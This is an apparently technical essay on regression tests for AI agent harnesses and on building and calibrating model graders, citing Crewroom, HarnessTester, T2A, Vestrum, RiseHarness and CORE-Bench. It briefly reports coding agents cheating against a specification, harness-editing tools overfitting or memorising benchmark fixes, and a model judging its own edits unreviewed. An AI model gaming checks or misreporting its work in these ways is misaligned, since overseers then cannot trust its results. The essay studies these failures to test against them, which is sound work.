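As an invented example, suppose a defect has a 2% chance of returning in any year, and each unnoticed return would take 20 hours of work to deal with. A perfect test would then save 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, a year on average. Maintaining two strings in a list takes far less time than that. But a test that controls a web browser and raises a false alarm once a month would take three hours a year if someone spent 15 minutes on each alarm. Even that test could be worthwhile if it guarded against a security hole or lost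 data, because the damage could be so large. The chance of a return is usually the hardest number to estimate, and the studies of faulty fixes suggest that developers shouldn't assume it is close to zero.

A team can sometimes reduce the work a test requires instead of dropping it. A fault in a game may appear only after a long series of moves, which a full test must repeat after every change. Peng and colleagues tried this with an AI agent that worked from the screen, but it used about 408,000 tokens per attempt and never completed a task. Their own tool saves the program's state just before the fault, so that later tests can start there. Replaying these saved states doesn't require a language model, and 98.9% of 1,361 replays produced the same result as the first run. The replays also distinguished the faulty version from the repaired one for seven of eight defects that the projects' own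 tests had missed.

A defect doesn't need a new test if an existing test already fails because of it and points to the cause, or if the team has removed the affected feature. A spelling mistake in a help page needs only a correction, unless another program depends on the exact text. If a defect appears only in some runs, a single pass or fail is weak evidence, so the team needs to run the test repeatedly before it can require a pass for merging.

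The team should also decide what the program ought to do before adding a permanent test. In 2026 a user reported to Django that its URL validator accepts the NUL character (code zero), which many databases reject. The security team did not consider this a vulnerability, because Django's forms already reject the character. The user submitted a fix with tests, but an automatic process closed the pull request because the maintainers had not yet accepted the report as a bug. If they decide that the validator should reject NUL, the test will take one line. Adding it permanently before then would make one user's proposal a requirement for everyone who works on the validator.

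## Agent harness defects written down as rules to test

Django's username validator takes one string and always gives the same result for the same string, so two short strings are enough to test it. An agent harness has far more to do. It runs a model's tools, keeps its history, shows results to a person, reads each reply as it arrives, enforces the limits on what the model may do without asking, and recovers from network failures.

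An ordinary unit test calls one function with one input, but many harness faults appear only after a particular sequence of events. Suppose a model asks for two files at once and the second file arrives first. A harness that keeps its open requests in a simple queue will mark the wrong one as finished. If the connection closes halfway through a reply, the harness may save the fragment as a complete answer. If the program crashes after running a command but before saving the result, nothing shows whether the command ran. Claude Code's caching bug appeared only after an idle hour. Separate code draws the screen, so the display can also be wrong when the saved record is right.

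### Decisions, invariants and cause classes

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) collects such faults from the development of Crewroom, a private desktop harness, and turns them into 30 *decision cards*. Each card covers one decision a harness builder must make, such as what happens when somebody presses Stop. It lists the options and their drawbacks, the troublesome corner cases, and a test. It also states an *invariant*, a rule that must hold whichever option the builder chooses. For example, after Stop, the harness must not start a new tool or send a new request to the model.

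An invariant covers every way of breaking a rule, not just the one failure described in a bug report, so its tests can include cases that nobody has reported. The invariants on the 30 cards have 83 clauses in total. Joshi labels 56 of these "tested", meaning that a check passed on every case it tried. Another 12 are "believed", because Joshi had reasons to expect them to hold but no complete passing test. The other 15 are "open", and Joshi's runs had already shown 13 of them to be false in Crewroom.

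Joshi also sorts the corner cases into six cause classes, so that someone who finds one fault can look for others like it.

| Cause class | Example | Cheap way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers: two components interpret the same thing differently | The permission checker takes a command for a harmless one, but the shell runs something else | Give both the same generated inputs and compare |
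| Unlisted path: no rule covers some tool, exit or mode | An upload tool can open files that the harness hides from commands | List every tool automatically and test each one |
| Untrue text: the model or the person reads something false | The harness reports a command as aborted while it is still running | Check the exact text for each cause |
| Loose state: a counter, clock or queue exists in several places or doesn't reset | The wrong request shows as finished | Use a fake clock, count requests, kill and restart the program |
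| Borrowed authority: something acts with rights the person never gave it | A downloaded project's settings file lets its own programs run | Plant such a file and confirm that nothing changes |
| Blind test: a test cannot fail or never runs | Nobody runs the tests for one mode of the harness | Plant faults, and count the tests that exist against those that ran |

Some faults fit more than one class, and Joshi offers the list as a reading aid, without claiming that it is complete.

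### A wrong time on the screen

When a model's service is overloaded, Crewroom keeps retrying and shows the time at which it will give up. Joshi tested this by answering every request with an overload error. The time shown was ten minutes after the start, but Crewroom gave up after little more than four minutes. Anyone who left and came back at the time shown would have found an agent that had been idle for five or six minutes.

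Crewroom stops retrying after ten minutes or five waiting periods, whichever comes first. Under constant overload, the five waiting periods run out first, but the line on the screen shows only the ten-minute deadline.

The result is untrue text, so the next step is to check the harness's other messages about waiting and failure. Joshi found that during the same overload, Crewroom sent 18 requests but never showed more than "try 2 of 10". One part of the program tried three times in each of six rounds, and the count restarted every round. In other runs, Joshi found that a countdown went up instead of down and that Crewroom labelled a model's refusal as an empty reply.

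The invariant is that the stop time on the screen must match when the harness actually gives up. To test it, a developer can make a fake service return overload errors, move a fake clock forward until the harness gives up, and compare that time with the one on the screen. Joshi's card describes a test with a service that never answers. A harness could pass that test and still show the wrong time under overload, because a different limit may end the wait, so the test needs a case for each limit. It should accept any repair that makes the two times agree, whether the developer removes one limit or shows whichever comes first. Joshi lists this clause as open, so Crewroom still had the fault when the paper appeared.

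### Fake services and planted changes

Joshi's tests use a *scripted provider*, a fake model service that returns prepared replies, so a team can test each change to its retry code without waiting for a real outage. A reply can be complete, cut off, malformed or missing. A fake clock lets minutes of retries run in milliseconds.

Joshi also used *fault injection*, or deliberately causing failures. A small program between Crewroom and a real model service added one fault at a time, such as a 30-second delay or a dropped connection. Joshi recommends at least one real run for each family of models, because a script doesn't reproduce the timing of real services or the behavior of real models. The recorded real runs covered only one family. Joshi also recommends checking the screen in the installed application, because unit tests had passed while that application was wrong. In one case the fake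 clock had hidden a real wait, and in another the screen showed the user a sentence meant for the model.

Before restructuring the code, Joshi recorded what Crewroom did in each scenario, including its requests, saved records and output. One command now replays all the scenarios, 150 of them with faults, and fails if anything differs. It takes about four minutes.

Joshi then deliberately changed the program to see whether the recordings would catch the changes. Swapping the order of two results made 20 scenarios fail. The recordings also caught the change when Joshi lowered a value in a retry rule from four to three.

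The recordings take their expected answers from an existing program, so they preserve its faults. They all passed on the version of Crewroom that failed 14 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist.

The recordings also protect only the modes that somebody tests. Crewroom's engine can run directly or exchange messages with a window through a data channel called a pipe. The default test run covered only the direct mode, and all its checks passed. When Joshi ran every scenario both ways, 32 recordings and six test files for the pipe mode were failing. Joshi's rule is that the automatic checks must run every existing test and block any change that fails one. Even then, only 41 of the 65 scenarios meant for both modes can run through the pipe.

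### A sentence in the prompt and a rule in the code

One small model tended to finish its work, write a closing message, and then write it again in other words. Joshi tried three remedies, with ten real runs for each.

| Change | Runs with a duplicate closing message |
|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 |
| A sentence in the prompt against repeating | 5 of 10 |
| The same sentence and a reworded tool result | 4 of 10 |
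| A rule for what the harness displays | 0 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to show that the sentence made things worse. If it had no effect and the true rate were 30%, ten runs would still produce five or more duplicates about 15% of the time. The sentence may even have helped slightly, but an operator who needed the duplicates to stop could not rely on it.

The display rule works whether or not the model follows instructions, because the harness controls what it shows. But the model may still spend time writing the second message, and a careless rule could hide one that contains something new. The rule also works only where the harness can recognise the event. No display rule could have made the coding agents in Ozer and Nti's experiment follow the specification, whereas three clearer instructions stopped the cheating. Joshi advises counting how often the habit occurs before and after any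 change of wording, and preferring a rule in the code where one is possible.

### What the self-assessment can show

Joshi applied the 30-item checklist to Crewroom. Eleven items held, 14 did not, and five were untested. One counterexample was enough to fail an item, and the 14 failures came from 12 distinct observations. Most scenarios ran once, with a scripted provider, in a mode that takes a single prompt and exits. The result is therefore a list of known faults, not a measure of how often Crewroom fails.

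Some of those faults would matter a great deal to an operator. In each of three runs, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end. If the command had been deleting files, it would have kept deleting them while the operator believed the rest were safe.

One person built the harness, wrote the checklist, set the scoring rule and gave the verdicts. Crewroom is private and Joshi has not published the test tools, so nobody else can repeat the assessment. The unflattering score makes it less likely that Joshi was trying to promote the product, but it can't show whether another assessor would agree or whether other harnesses have the same faults.

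### Tests in other projects

Ten open-source harnesses give a broader picture. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, looked at the code in each harness that depends on what a model returns, planted small faults in it automatically, and ran the project's own tests. On average the tests caught 33.6% of the faults, with a range from 3.6% for RD-Agent to 70.9% for Kimi Code. About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests did run, without noticing anything wrong. (Some planted changes make no difference to a program's behaviour, so even excellent tests would score below 100%.)

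The researchers also sampled 700 points where this code chooses between two or more paths. Existing tests tried every outcome at 38% of the points that handle tool requests, but at only 18% of those that deal with error recovery. Tool requests have a fixed format, so a developer can easily write a valid one, but to test recovery the developer has to recreate everything that led up to the error. Kimi Code has reusable fake models, scripted conversations and local servers to recreate such conditions, much like Joshi's scripted provider. Xiong and colleagues think these tools explain Kimi Code's good result, though their evidence is a comparison with one other project, OpenClaw.

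They then built HarnessTester, in which a language model writes tests with guidance about the data and sequences that the parts of a harness require from one another. On 250 real bugs that developers had already fixed, its tests exposed 43, while the better of two general-purpose tools exposed two. Without the guidance, its tests exposed 15. All the tools were told which functions each fix had changed, and finding the bugs without that information would have been harder. Another seven tests failed before the fix and passed after it for the wrong reason, for example because they treated it as correct for the harness to accept a request with a required field missing.

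HarnessTester found 88 previously unreported bugs in the latest versions of the projects, and developers have confirmed 69 of them. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The program was supposed to remove passwords and similar secrets before saving its history, but it missed a secret in a list inside another list. An ordinary test with a secret in a simple text field would have passed.

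Hua (2026), in *Beyond the Agent Harness*, gives a smaller example from a pipeline in which coding agents work on six projects. One project had a defect in a medical form, and the faulty code passed all ten of its old tests. The repaired version passed 12 new tests. When Hua ran those on the old code, two failed, both on Unicode handling, so only those two are fail-to-pass tests. This is a single case, and the figures come from the pipeline's operator, who also took part in the repair.

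In another project, a page kept asking for clarification after it was no longer needed. Hua had 73 checks ready before the repairs arrived, and the faulty version failed 50 of them. Two separate repairs passed all 73, but one repair still showed "clarification needed" after a person had answered the question, because no check covered that state of the screen.

For each failure, Hua records where the defect began, which control should have stopped it, and which part the repair changed. Recording these separately prevents a common confusion between fixing a control and fixing the defect. For example, adding Crewroom's pipe mode to the default test run closes the gap in the controls but doesn't repair whatever made the 32 recordings fail. However, records often lack the detail this classification needs. When two language models classified 20 incidents this way, each model marked between eight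 and 13 of them as undetermined or unrecorded for each field.

### Harness repairs by a language model

Joshi and Hua traced their defects largely by hand. Three tools from autumn 2026 use a language model for much of this work. It reads the records of an agent's failed runs, proposes a cause, edits the harness and tests the edit. The tools don't change the agent's own model.

*Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes T2A, a tool that groups similar failures and compares them with successful runs to check each proposed cause. In the paper's example, the harness already had the instructions the agent needed, but a setting kept them out of the model's input. T2A changed the setting, because rewriting the instructions would have had no effect.

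Before testing an edit, T2A writes down three conditions. The tasks it is trying to repair must improve, a set of *protected tasks* that already succeed must keep succeeding, and the records must show that the edit took effect. Without the last condition, T2A could credit a lucky result to an edit that never ran. In the illustration, the new setting helped the target task but broke related ones, so T2A rejected it.

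Protected tasks guard against repairs that do too much. In Joshi's case, a change that hid credential files from Crewroom's agents passed a security review, but afterwards an agent working in a subfolder could not read its own project's settings. Joshi's rule is now to run a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change.

In T2A, the model that edits the harness also chooses the protected tasks, writes the conditions and judges whether the edit meets them, and no researcher reviews its verdicts. This has the same weakness as letting a coding agent write the regression test for its own fix.

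There is still good evidence that T2A's instructions help. Wang and colleagues added them to an existing tool, Meta-Harness, without changing how it chooses between versions. On unseen tasks from ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the average score rose from 31.0 to 52.6. All three attempts with the new instructions beat all three with the old ones. The comparison tested the instructions as a whole, so it can't show how much the protected tasks contributed.

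The records also show why a total score is a poor guide to whether a repair worked. On AppWorld, where an agent uses several applications on a person's behalf, a small model had failed 384 tasks because it could not call the applications properly. With the final harness, it completed 216 of them, made the calls but got the content wrong in 150, and failed the other 18 for the original reason. The repairs removed the original fault from 366 tasks, but 150 of those still counted as failures.

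### Gains on tasks the tools had not seen

A tool that edits a harness until its development tasks pass can overfit to those tasks. The danger is greatest when there are few tasks, because the easiest way to improve results is to copy their answers, names or file paths into the harness. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool designed for this situation. It learns from one to ten long tasks, and a filter rejects edits that contain facts about those tasks before the edits are run. On PathBench, where an agent labels cells in tissue samples, the filter rejected five of 19 proposed edits.

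The third tool, RiseHarness, comes from a different team than T2A. It starts from tasks that the same model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reason that the model must be capable of these tasks, so changing the harness may be enough to make it succeed more often.

The table shows some of the results on tasks that the tools did not use for development.

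| Tool | Test | Starting harness | Revised harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2A | Three environments, with Qwen3.5-27B | 48.7 | 89.4 |
| T2A | Three environments, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.0 | 90.8 |
| Vestrum | Terminal-Bench 4 Hard, share of checks passed | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| Vestrum | PathBench, agreement with an expert's labels | 67.5% | 77.8% |
| RiseHarness | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with GPT-6 Sol | 78.7% | 81.7% |
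| RiseHarness | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.2% | 75.3% |

The rows can't be used to rank the tools, because T2A started from little more than a basic prompt, which left a lot of room for improvement, while Vestrum started from Claude Code in both of these tests. With DeepSeek, other methods beat T2A on two of the five sets of test tasks. Vestrum's figure for Terminal-Bench counts individual checks on eight tasks. Neither version of the harness passed every check on any of those tasks, so an operator who needed the whole task done would have seen no improvement.

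All these gains are on unseen tasks, but some of those tasks closely resemble the ones used for development. For example, PathBench's test samples come from the same microscope slide as its development samples. Vestrum's filter can reject a copied file path, but it can't detect a rule that looks general but happens to suit one benchmark. Parashar and colleagues ran only one search for each test and have not yet run the unseen tasks without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown. They also cite two earlier studies as a warning. In one, such edits often memorised fixes. In the other, a tool that learned from five games improved little on new games.

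RiseHarness shows how choosing among versions can exaggerate a gain. Its main results table lists a 7.3-point improvement with DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but for the version that scored highest on that same test. The version the researchers selected using the development tasks gained 3.1 points, or 11 more successful runs out of 356. The 3.1-point gain is the relevant figure because a team has to choose a version before it knows the results on unseen tasks. The selected version scored 75.3%, slightly below a rival harness at 76.1%.

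The gain in consistency was larger. DeepSeek completed 37% of the development tasks in all four attempts with the original harness, and 51% with the revised one. The share it completed at least once rose only from 71% to 73%, so RiseHarness mostly made the model more dependable at tasks it could already do. On the unseen tasks, the share completed in all four attempts rose by 6.7 percentage points. For an operator who runs a task only once, this consistency can matter more than the model occasionally completing a task it couldn't do before.

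RiseHarness accepts a new version if its total pass rate goes up. When designing an edit, it looks at tasks that always succeeded, but it doesn't require each of them to keep succeeding. It can therefore accept a version that repairs five tasks and breaks three others, which would leave the people who relied on those three worse off. T2A prevents this for the tasks on its protected list.

### Checks inside the harness

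Some of the edits these tools kept are checks that run while the agent works. On repair tasks, Vestrum makes Claude Code state what must stay true of the program and write a small test script before it first changes an existing file. This resembles Joshi's invariants, except that the agent writes a new one for each task.

Checking answers after they were finished worked less well than checking earlier. On AMA-Bench, which asks questions about an agent's past actions, Vestrum tried a reviewer that examined every answer. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, correcting five wrong ones and spoiling nine right ones. On another test, a similar reviewer improved two answers and made six worse. Vestrum kept neither reviewer. For AMA-Bench it kept a check that compares each note with its source when the agent saves it. During development, this check repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. The search did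 not test every possible reviewer, and one that looked only at questions about counting and state corrected six answers and spoiled four.

Such rules may also suit only one model. RiseHarness required DeepSeek to meet stricter demands for evidence before declaring a task finished, and it helped GPT-6 Sol recover interrupted sessions. When Wang and colleagues swapped the two harnesses, each model did worse than with its own. Joshi similarly warns that the reminders and forced retries developers add for weak models can hold back a stronger one. When the model changes, a team should measure each of these rules again on real runs and remove those that no longer help.

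## Complaints that need judgement: graders, repeated runs and calibration

A developer can check the stop time on Crewroom's screen against the moment when the program gives up. Many complaints about AI systems, such as that an assistant searches the web for everything or that its tone is wrong, have no exact right output to compare with. Some faults appear in only one conversation out of ten, so a developer who tries the user's question once will probably see nothing wrong. A team can still turn these complaints into checks, but it first has to decide what counts as a fault and how many runs to examine.

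### Testing both directions

Anthropic faced this problem with web search in Claude's chat app, and says it learned firsthand that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization." If a check contains only questions that need a search, such as ones about today's weather, and passes the assistant whenever it searches, then an assistant that searches every time gets full marks. A team that adjusts its prompt to raise that score may end up with an assistant that looks up things it already knows.

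Its evaluation therefore includes both questions that call for a search, like the weather, and questions that Claude should answer from memory, like who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the evaluation. Anthropic hasn't published the scores, so outsiders can't tell how much unnecessary searching remained.

Some invented figures show what the second group of questions adds:

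| Instruction in the prompt | Searches when it should | Answers from memory when it should |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 95% |
| "Search if you are unsure" | 98% | 40% |
| "Search if the answer may have changed" | 94% | 90% |

Someone who saw only the middle column would choose the second instruction, which causes the complaint the team is trying to prevent. The two rates should also be reported separately. If an assistant goes from 90% on both to 100% and 80%, its average stays the same, but it searches needlessly twice as often.

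A third group of questions, those with no answer, may be necessary. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a study from Apple, found that searching generally improved models' answers to answerable questions but made them worse at declining unanswerable ones. The problem also grew as a conversation went on, and a set of single questions would miss that growth.

In the search evaluation, the model should behave in opposite ways on the two groups, but other complaints need pairs of requests that it should handle the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. A grader who saw only one reply could hardly notice the difference. Pairs can also be used for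 complaints about tone. A check for flattery needs both good work and poor work, because otherwise a model can pass by being cold to everyone.

### From transcripts to a criterion

Before anyone writes test cases, someone has to find out what the complaint refers to. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) uses the example of an apartment-rental assistant. A reviewer reads about 50 transcripts of failed conversations and writes a short note on each error, such as offering a tour at an unavailable time. The reviewer then groups the notes and counts how many fall in each group. If 35% of the failures concern tours and 10% concern formatting, the team knows to start with tours.

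OpenAI's group of formatting errors contains a list of amenities written as one block of text and a broken link to a floor plan. These probably have different causes, since a clearer prompt might fix the list but could not supply a correct link. If a single "formatting" grader covered both, a change in its score would not show which one had improved.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, call this reading of transcripts the most important activity in evaluation. Their longer guide, *AI Evals*, advises reviewers to record whatever made the product less useful and to leave the cause until the team has decided which problems to fix, because looking for causes too early slows reviewers down and makes their notes worse. A team can follow both pieces of advice by grouping its notes by symptom first, then splitting a group by cause before building a check.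 Husain and Shankar also recommend reading at least 30 transcripts before asking an AI agent to find similar failures, because the agent's guesses can influence what a reviewer notices.

Some complaints don't need a grader. Many teams discover that they never told the model they wanted short answers, and adding a line to the prompt may fix the problem.

For the remaining failures, the team needs a criterion that meets Anthropic's standard of two experts agreeing independently. "Don't search unnecessarily" fails that standard. If a user asks who runs Apple, one expert might accept an answer from memory, while another would want a search because the CEO may have changed. "Search if the answer may have changed since the model's training" settles this case. Other cases, such as the population of a town, are still doubtful, and the team can decide those individually or leave them out.

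### Criteria that change during grading

People often don't know their own criteria until they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build graders for a model's attempts to pick out the names in 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen searched for code or model graders that agreed with their marks.

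As they graded, participants noticed new kinds of bad output and wanted to add criteria for them. They also reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants at first rejected any output containing a word that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those that were mostly proper nouns. The researchers called this *criteria drift*. Some participants changed earlier marks, but one participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with previous marks.

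Two people could also mean different things by the same criterion. Everyone wanted outputs without hashtags, but given "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to return "Nike" and another wanted it to leave the name out. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the # character and so matched what only one of them wanted.

The study was small, and the participants had no stake in the tweets. It can't show how much criteria change in ordinary work, or whether the changes are improvements. Someone who relaxes a rule may have realised that it was too strict, or may have got used to what the model can do. In either case, a team that changes a criterion should recheck its old labels, because otherwise the labels mix two standards and no grader can agree with all of them.

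Later tools account for this. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents one that helps people work out scoring rules from the outputs by comparing outputs with the same score to those with different scores.

Experts disagree about when to write the criteria. Anthropic recommends building evaluations for planned abilities before an agent has them. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this because nobody can predict all the ways a language model will fail, though they make an exception for explicit rules such as never mentioning a competitor. The dispute matters less when the criteria come from a complaint, since the failure has already happened. Anthropic also suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures.

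### Choosing a grader

Anthropic advises grading with code where possible, with a language model where necessary, and with people mainly to check the other two. Code can check whether the assistant used its search tool in a transcript. Anthropic also advises grading what an agent produced and not the steps it took, because agents often find valid methods that nobody expected. This check is an exception because the user objects to one of the steps.

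Code can't check whether a reply is condescending, so a model or a person has to judge it. Husain and Shankar suggest a separate model grader for each kind of failure, with a pass or fail verdict instead of a score from 1 to 5, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4. Anthropic also recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information.

The next step is to compare the grader's verdicts with human labels. A single accuracy figure is misleading when most outputs are good. As OpenAI points out, a grader that passes everything can be 95% accurate without finding a failure. The team needs both the share of good outputs that the grader passes and the share of bad outputs that it fails.

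Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure. OpenAI puts about 20% of the examples in the grader's prompt, uses 40% to improve the grader and saves 40% for one final test. The final figures are still rough. If the final test set contains 40 bad outputs and the grader catches 32 of them, the catch rate is 80%, give or take about 12 points.

### Correcting the pass rate

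Once a team knows both rates, it can correct the grader's score. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good outputs and fails 80% of bad ones, so it wrongly passes the other 20%. If $\theta$ is the true share of good outputs, the share that the grader passes is

$$0.90\,\theta + 0.20\,(1-\theta)$$

If the grader passes 78% of all outputs, solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{0.78 + 0.80 - 1}{0.90 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.58}{0.70} \approx 83\%$$

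*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on correcting for errors in screening tests. This grader's uncorrected score understates any true rate above 67%, because its false rejects then outnumber its false accepts, and overstates any true rate below 67%. For example, a system that is right 30% of the time would score 41%.

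The corrected figure is less certain than it looks because the grader's two error rates are also estimates. Suppose the grader judged 500 outputs, and the team measured its error rates on 100 good and 100 bad examples. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 92% for the true rate. Ignoring the grader's errors would give an interval of 74% to 82%, which excludes the corrected figure.

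For a single measurement, the team would do better to skip the grader and have people label 200 randomly chosen outputs, which would give a margin of error of about 5 points instead of 9. Lee and colleagues calculate that a corrected model grader that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs beats human labels alone only if it is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On an easier benchmark, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

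A model grader becomes more useful when a team reuses the same labels to measure many versions of a product, but this assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on each version. Suppose the old version is right 80% of the time, and the grader above gives it 76%. A new version is right only 75% of the time, but its mistakes sound more convincing, so the grader passes half of them instead of a fifth. The grader therefore gives the new version 80%. If the team applies the old correction, the scores become 80% for the old version and 86% for the new one, and the team sees a 6-point improvement when accuracy actually fell by 5 points.

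*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real reversal of this kind. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by adding its two success rates and subtracting 1, which gives 0.70 for the invented grader, 1 for a perfect one and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying the grader's error rates from one model to both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends labelling some outputs from each model and checking whether the grader's quality differs between them before using the same correction for both.

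### How reliable model graders are

A good model grader can agree with human reviewers about as often as they agree with each other on some tasks. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on designing software specifications, two people agreed on 89.6% of 852 verdicts, and a single model verdict agreed with a person's 89.9% of the time.

A grader can agree with people on most answers and still be consistently stricter or more lenient than they are. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model grader with people on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The grader and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but in nearly all the disagreements, people accepted an answer that the grader rejected, often because it was true but lacked detail. People passed 72% of the answers and the grader passed 62%.

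Graders can also agree and make the same mistake. In Anthropic's test of political bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness as GPT-5 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral without doing what the user had asked. Anthropic found this by reading the cases, and the agreement rate alone would not have revealed it.

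The most detailed recent evidence comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which had 12 models mark 2,377 school essays. Each model marked each of its essays at least three times. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the average marks of the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, although all 12 agreed with human marks about equally well on which essays were better. Averaging a model's repeated marks made them steadier but no closer to the human marks. Changing the model version shifted the marks by up to 133 points.

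A team that upgrades its grader may therefore see its product's score drop even though the product hasn't changed. Sunkavalli proposes keeping a fixed set of outputs and having the grader mark them again at intervals. Those outputs can't change, so any shift in their marks must come from the grader. In the study, re-marking a set of 20 essays detected four of the five version changes.

A team can also test a grader with planted changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the conversation unchanged. The verdict should have reversed, but did so in only 16.8% of cases with the model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain such low rates.

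In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) altered the outputs instead. Some changes, such as adding a rule violation, should have affected the verdict, while others, such as adding blank lines or extra spaces, should not have. None of the four graders was reliable on all four benchmarks. Layout changes caused more trouble than any others on two of the three benchmarks where they were tried. The graders were also less stable when scoring from 1 to 6 than when answering yes or no, which supports Husain and Shankar's preference for pass or fail. Three of the benchmarks contributed only ten examples each, so the study is better evidence that these faults occur than of how common they are. A team can run the same tests on its own grader in an afternoon.

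### Defects that appear in some runs

Even a perfect grader doesn't solve the problem of intermittent defects. Suppose a defect appeared in 10% of runs before a repair. If the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing $n$ clean runs in a row is $0.9^n$. This is 5.2% for 28 runs and 4.7% for 29, so the team needs 29 clean runs to bring the chance below 5%. For a defect that appears in 1% of runs, the team needs 299.

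Twenty-nine clean runs are good evidence that the defect has become rarer, but not that it has gone. If the repair only halved the rate from 10% to 5%, 29 runs would all be clean 23% of the time. The team should also run the old version 29 times under the same conditions. Those runs have a 95% chance of showing the defect at least once, and if they don't, the test may not be reproducing the conditions that cause it.

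The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but Anthropic warns that leftover files from an earlier run or a shortage of memory can make several runs fail together. The calculation also assumes that the grader is reliable. A grader that rejects 10% of good outputs would pass a flawless program 29 times in a row only 4.7% of the time. A person should therefore read each failure before concluding that the defect is back.

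Two common measures summarise repeated runs. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. For a task that succeeds in 75% of runs, three attempts give

$$\text{pass@3} = 1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\% \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum 3} = 0.75^3 \approx 42\%$$

The right measure depends on how serious a failure is for the operator. Pass@3 suits a programmer who asks for three versions of a function and keeps the one that works, while a company whose assistant handles refunds needs pass^3 because each failure affects a customer.

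The 42% applies to a single task, or to a set of tasks that all succeed equally often. Suppose half the tasks in a set always succeed and the other half succeed in 50% of runs. The average success rate is still 75%, but the average pass^3 is 56%. A team therefore has to run each task several times instead of calculating pass^k from the average success rate.

Repeated runs also affect how strict a regression check should be. If a team blocks a release whenever a task fails once in five runs, it will block a version that succeeds 98% of the time about one time in ten. The team can tolerate occasional failures in tone but none that send a payment to the wrong person. Detecting a small change in a pass rate, such as Claude Code's 3% drop, takes far more runs.

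### When the check is the defect

Sometimes the agent's work is good and the evaluation is at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard, reports that the score rose to 78% when the team replaced its own agent harness, CORE-Agent, with the less restrictive Claude Code. Repairs to the grading and the tasks raised it to 95%.

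The grading fault came from a reasonable design. The benchmark's creators had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range predicted from those runs. If a calculation gave the same result every time, the range shrank to almost nothing, and the grader rejected answers with tiny numerical differences. Other tasks had vague instructions, so the grader rejected valid interpretations. The team read Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks and marked them all correct. It removed a ninth task, which was impossible because the paper's data was no longer online.

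Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored around 20%, because an agent that can't finish a task rarely gives a correct but unexpected answer. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is probably broken. A reference solution that passes every grader helps rule out a broken task in advance.

The harness had a larger effect, and it changed the order of the models. These are the scores from the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, before any correction by hand:

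| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 beat its successor by 9 points when both ran with CORE-Agent, but lost by 36 points with Claude Code. The leaderboard team doesn't know why, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models may have hindered a stronger one. Anyone who used the CORE-Agent scores to choose a model for Claude Code would have picked the one that performed worse there.

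To reach the 95%, the team looked only for wrongly rejected answers, so its corrections could only raise the score. The leaderboard gives a corrected figure only for Opus 4.5, so comparing it with the 62% for Sonnet 4.5 would be unfair to Sonnet. Reading only the failures also leaves wrongly accepted answers in place. The leaderboard team mentions that TauBench, another benchmark, had counted empty replies as successes, and a reviewer would find that fault only by reading the transcripts that passed.

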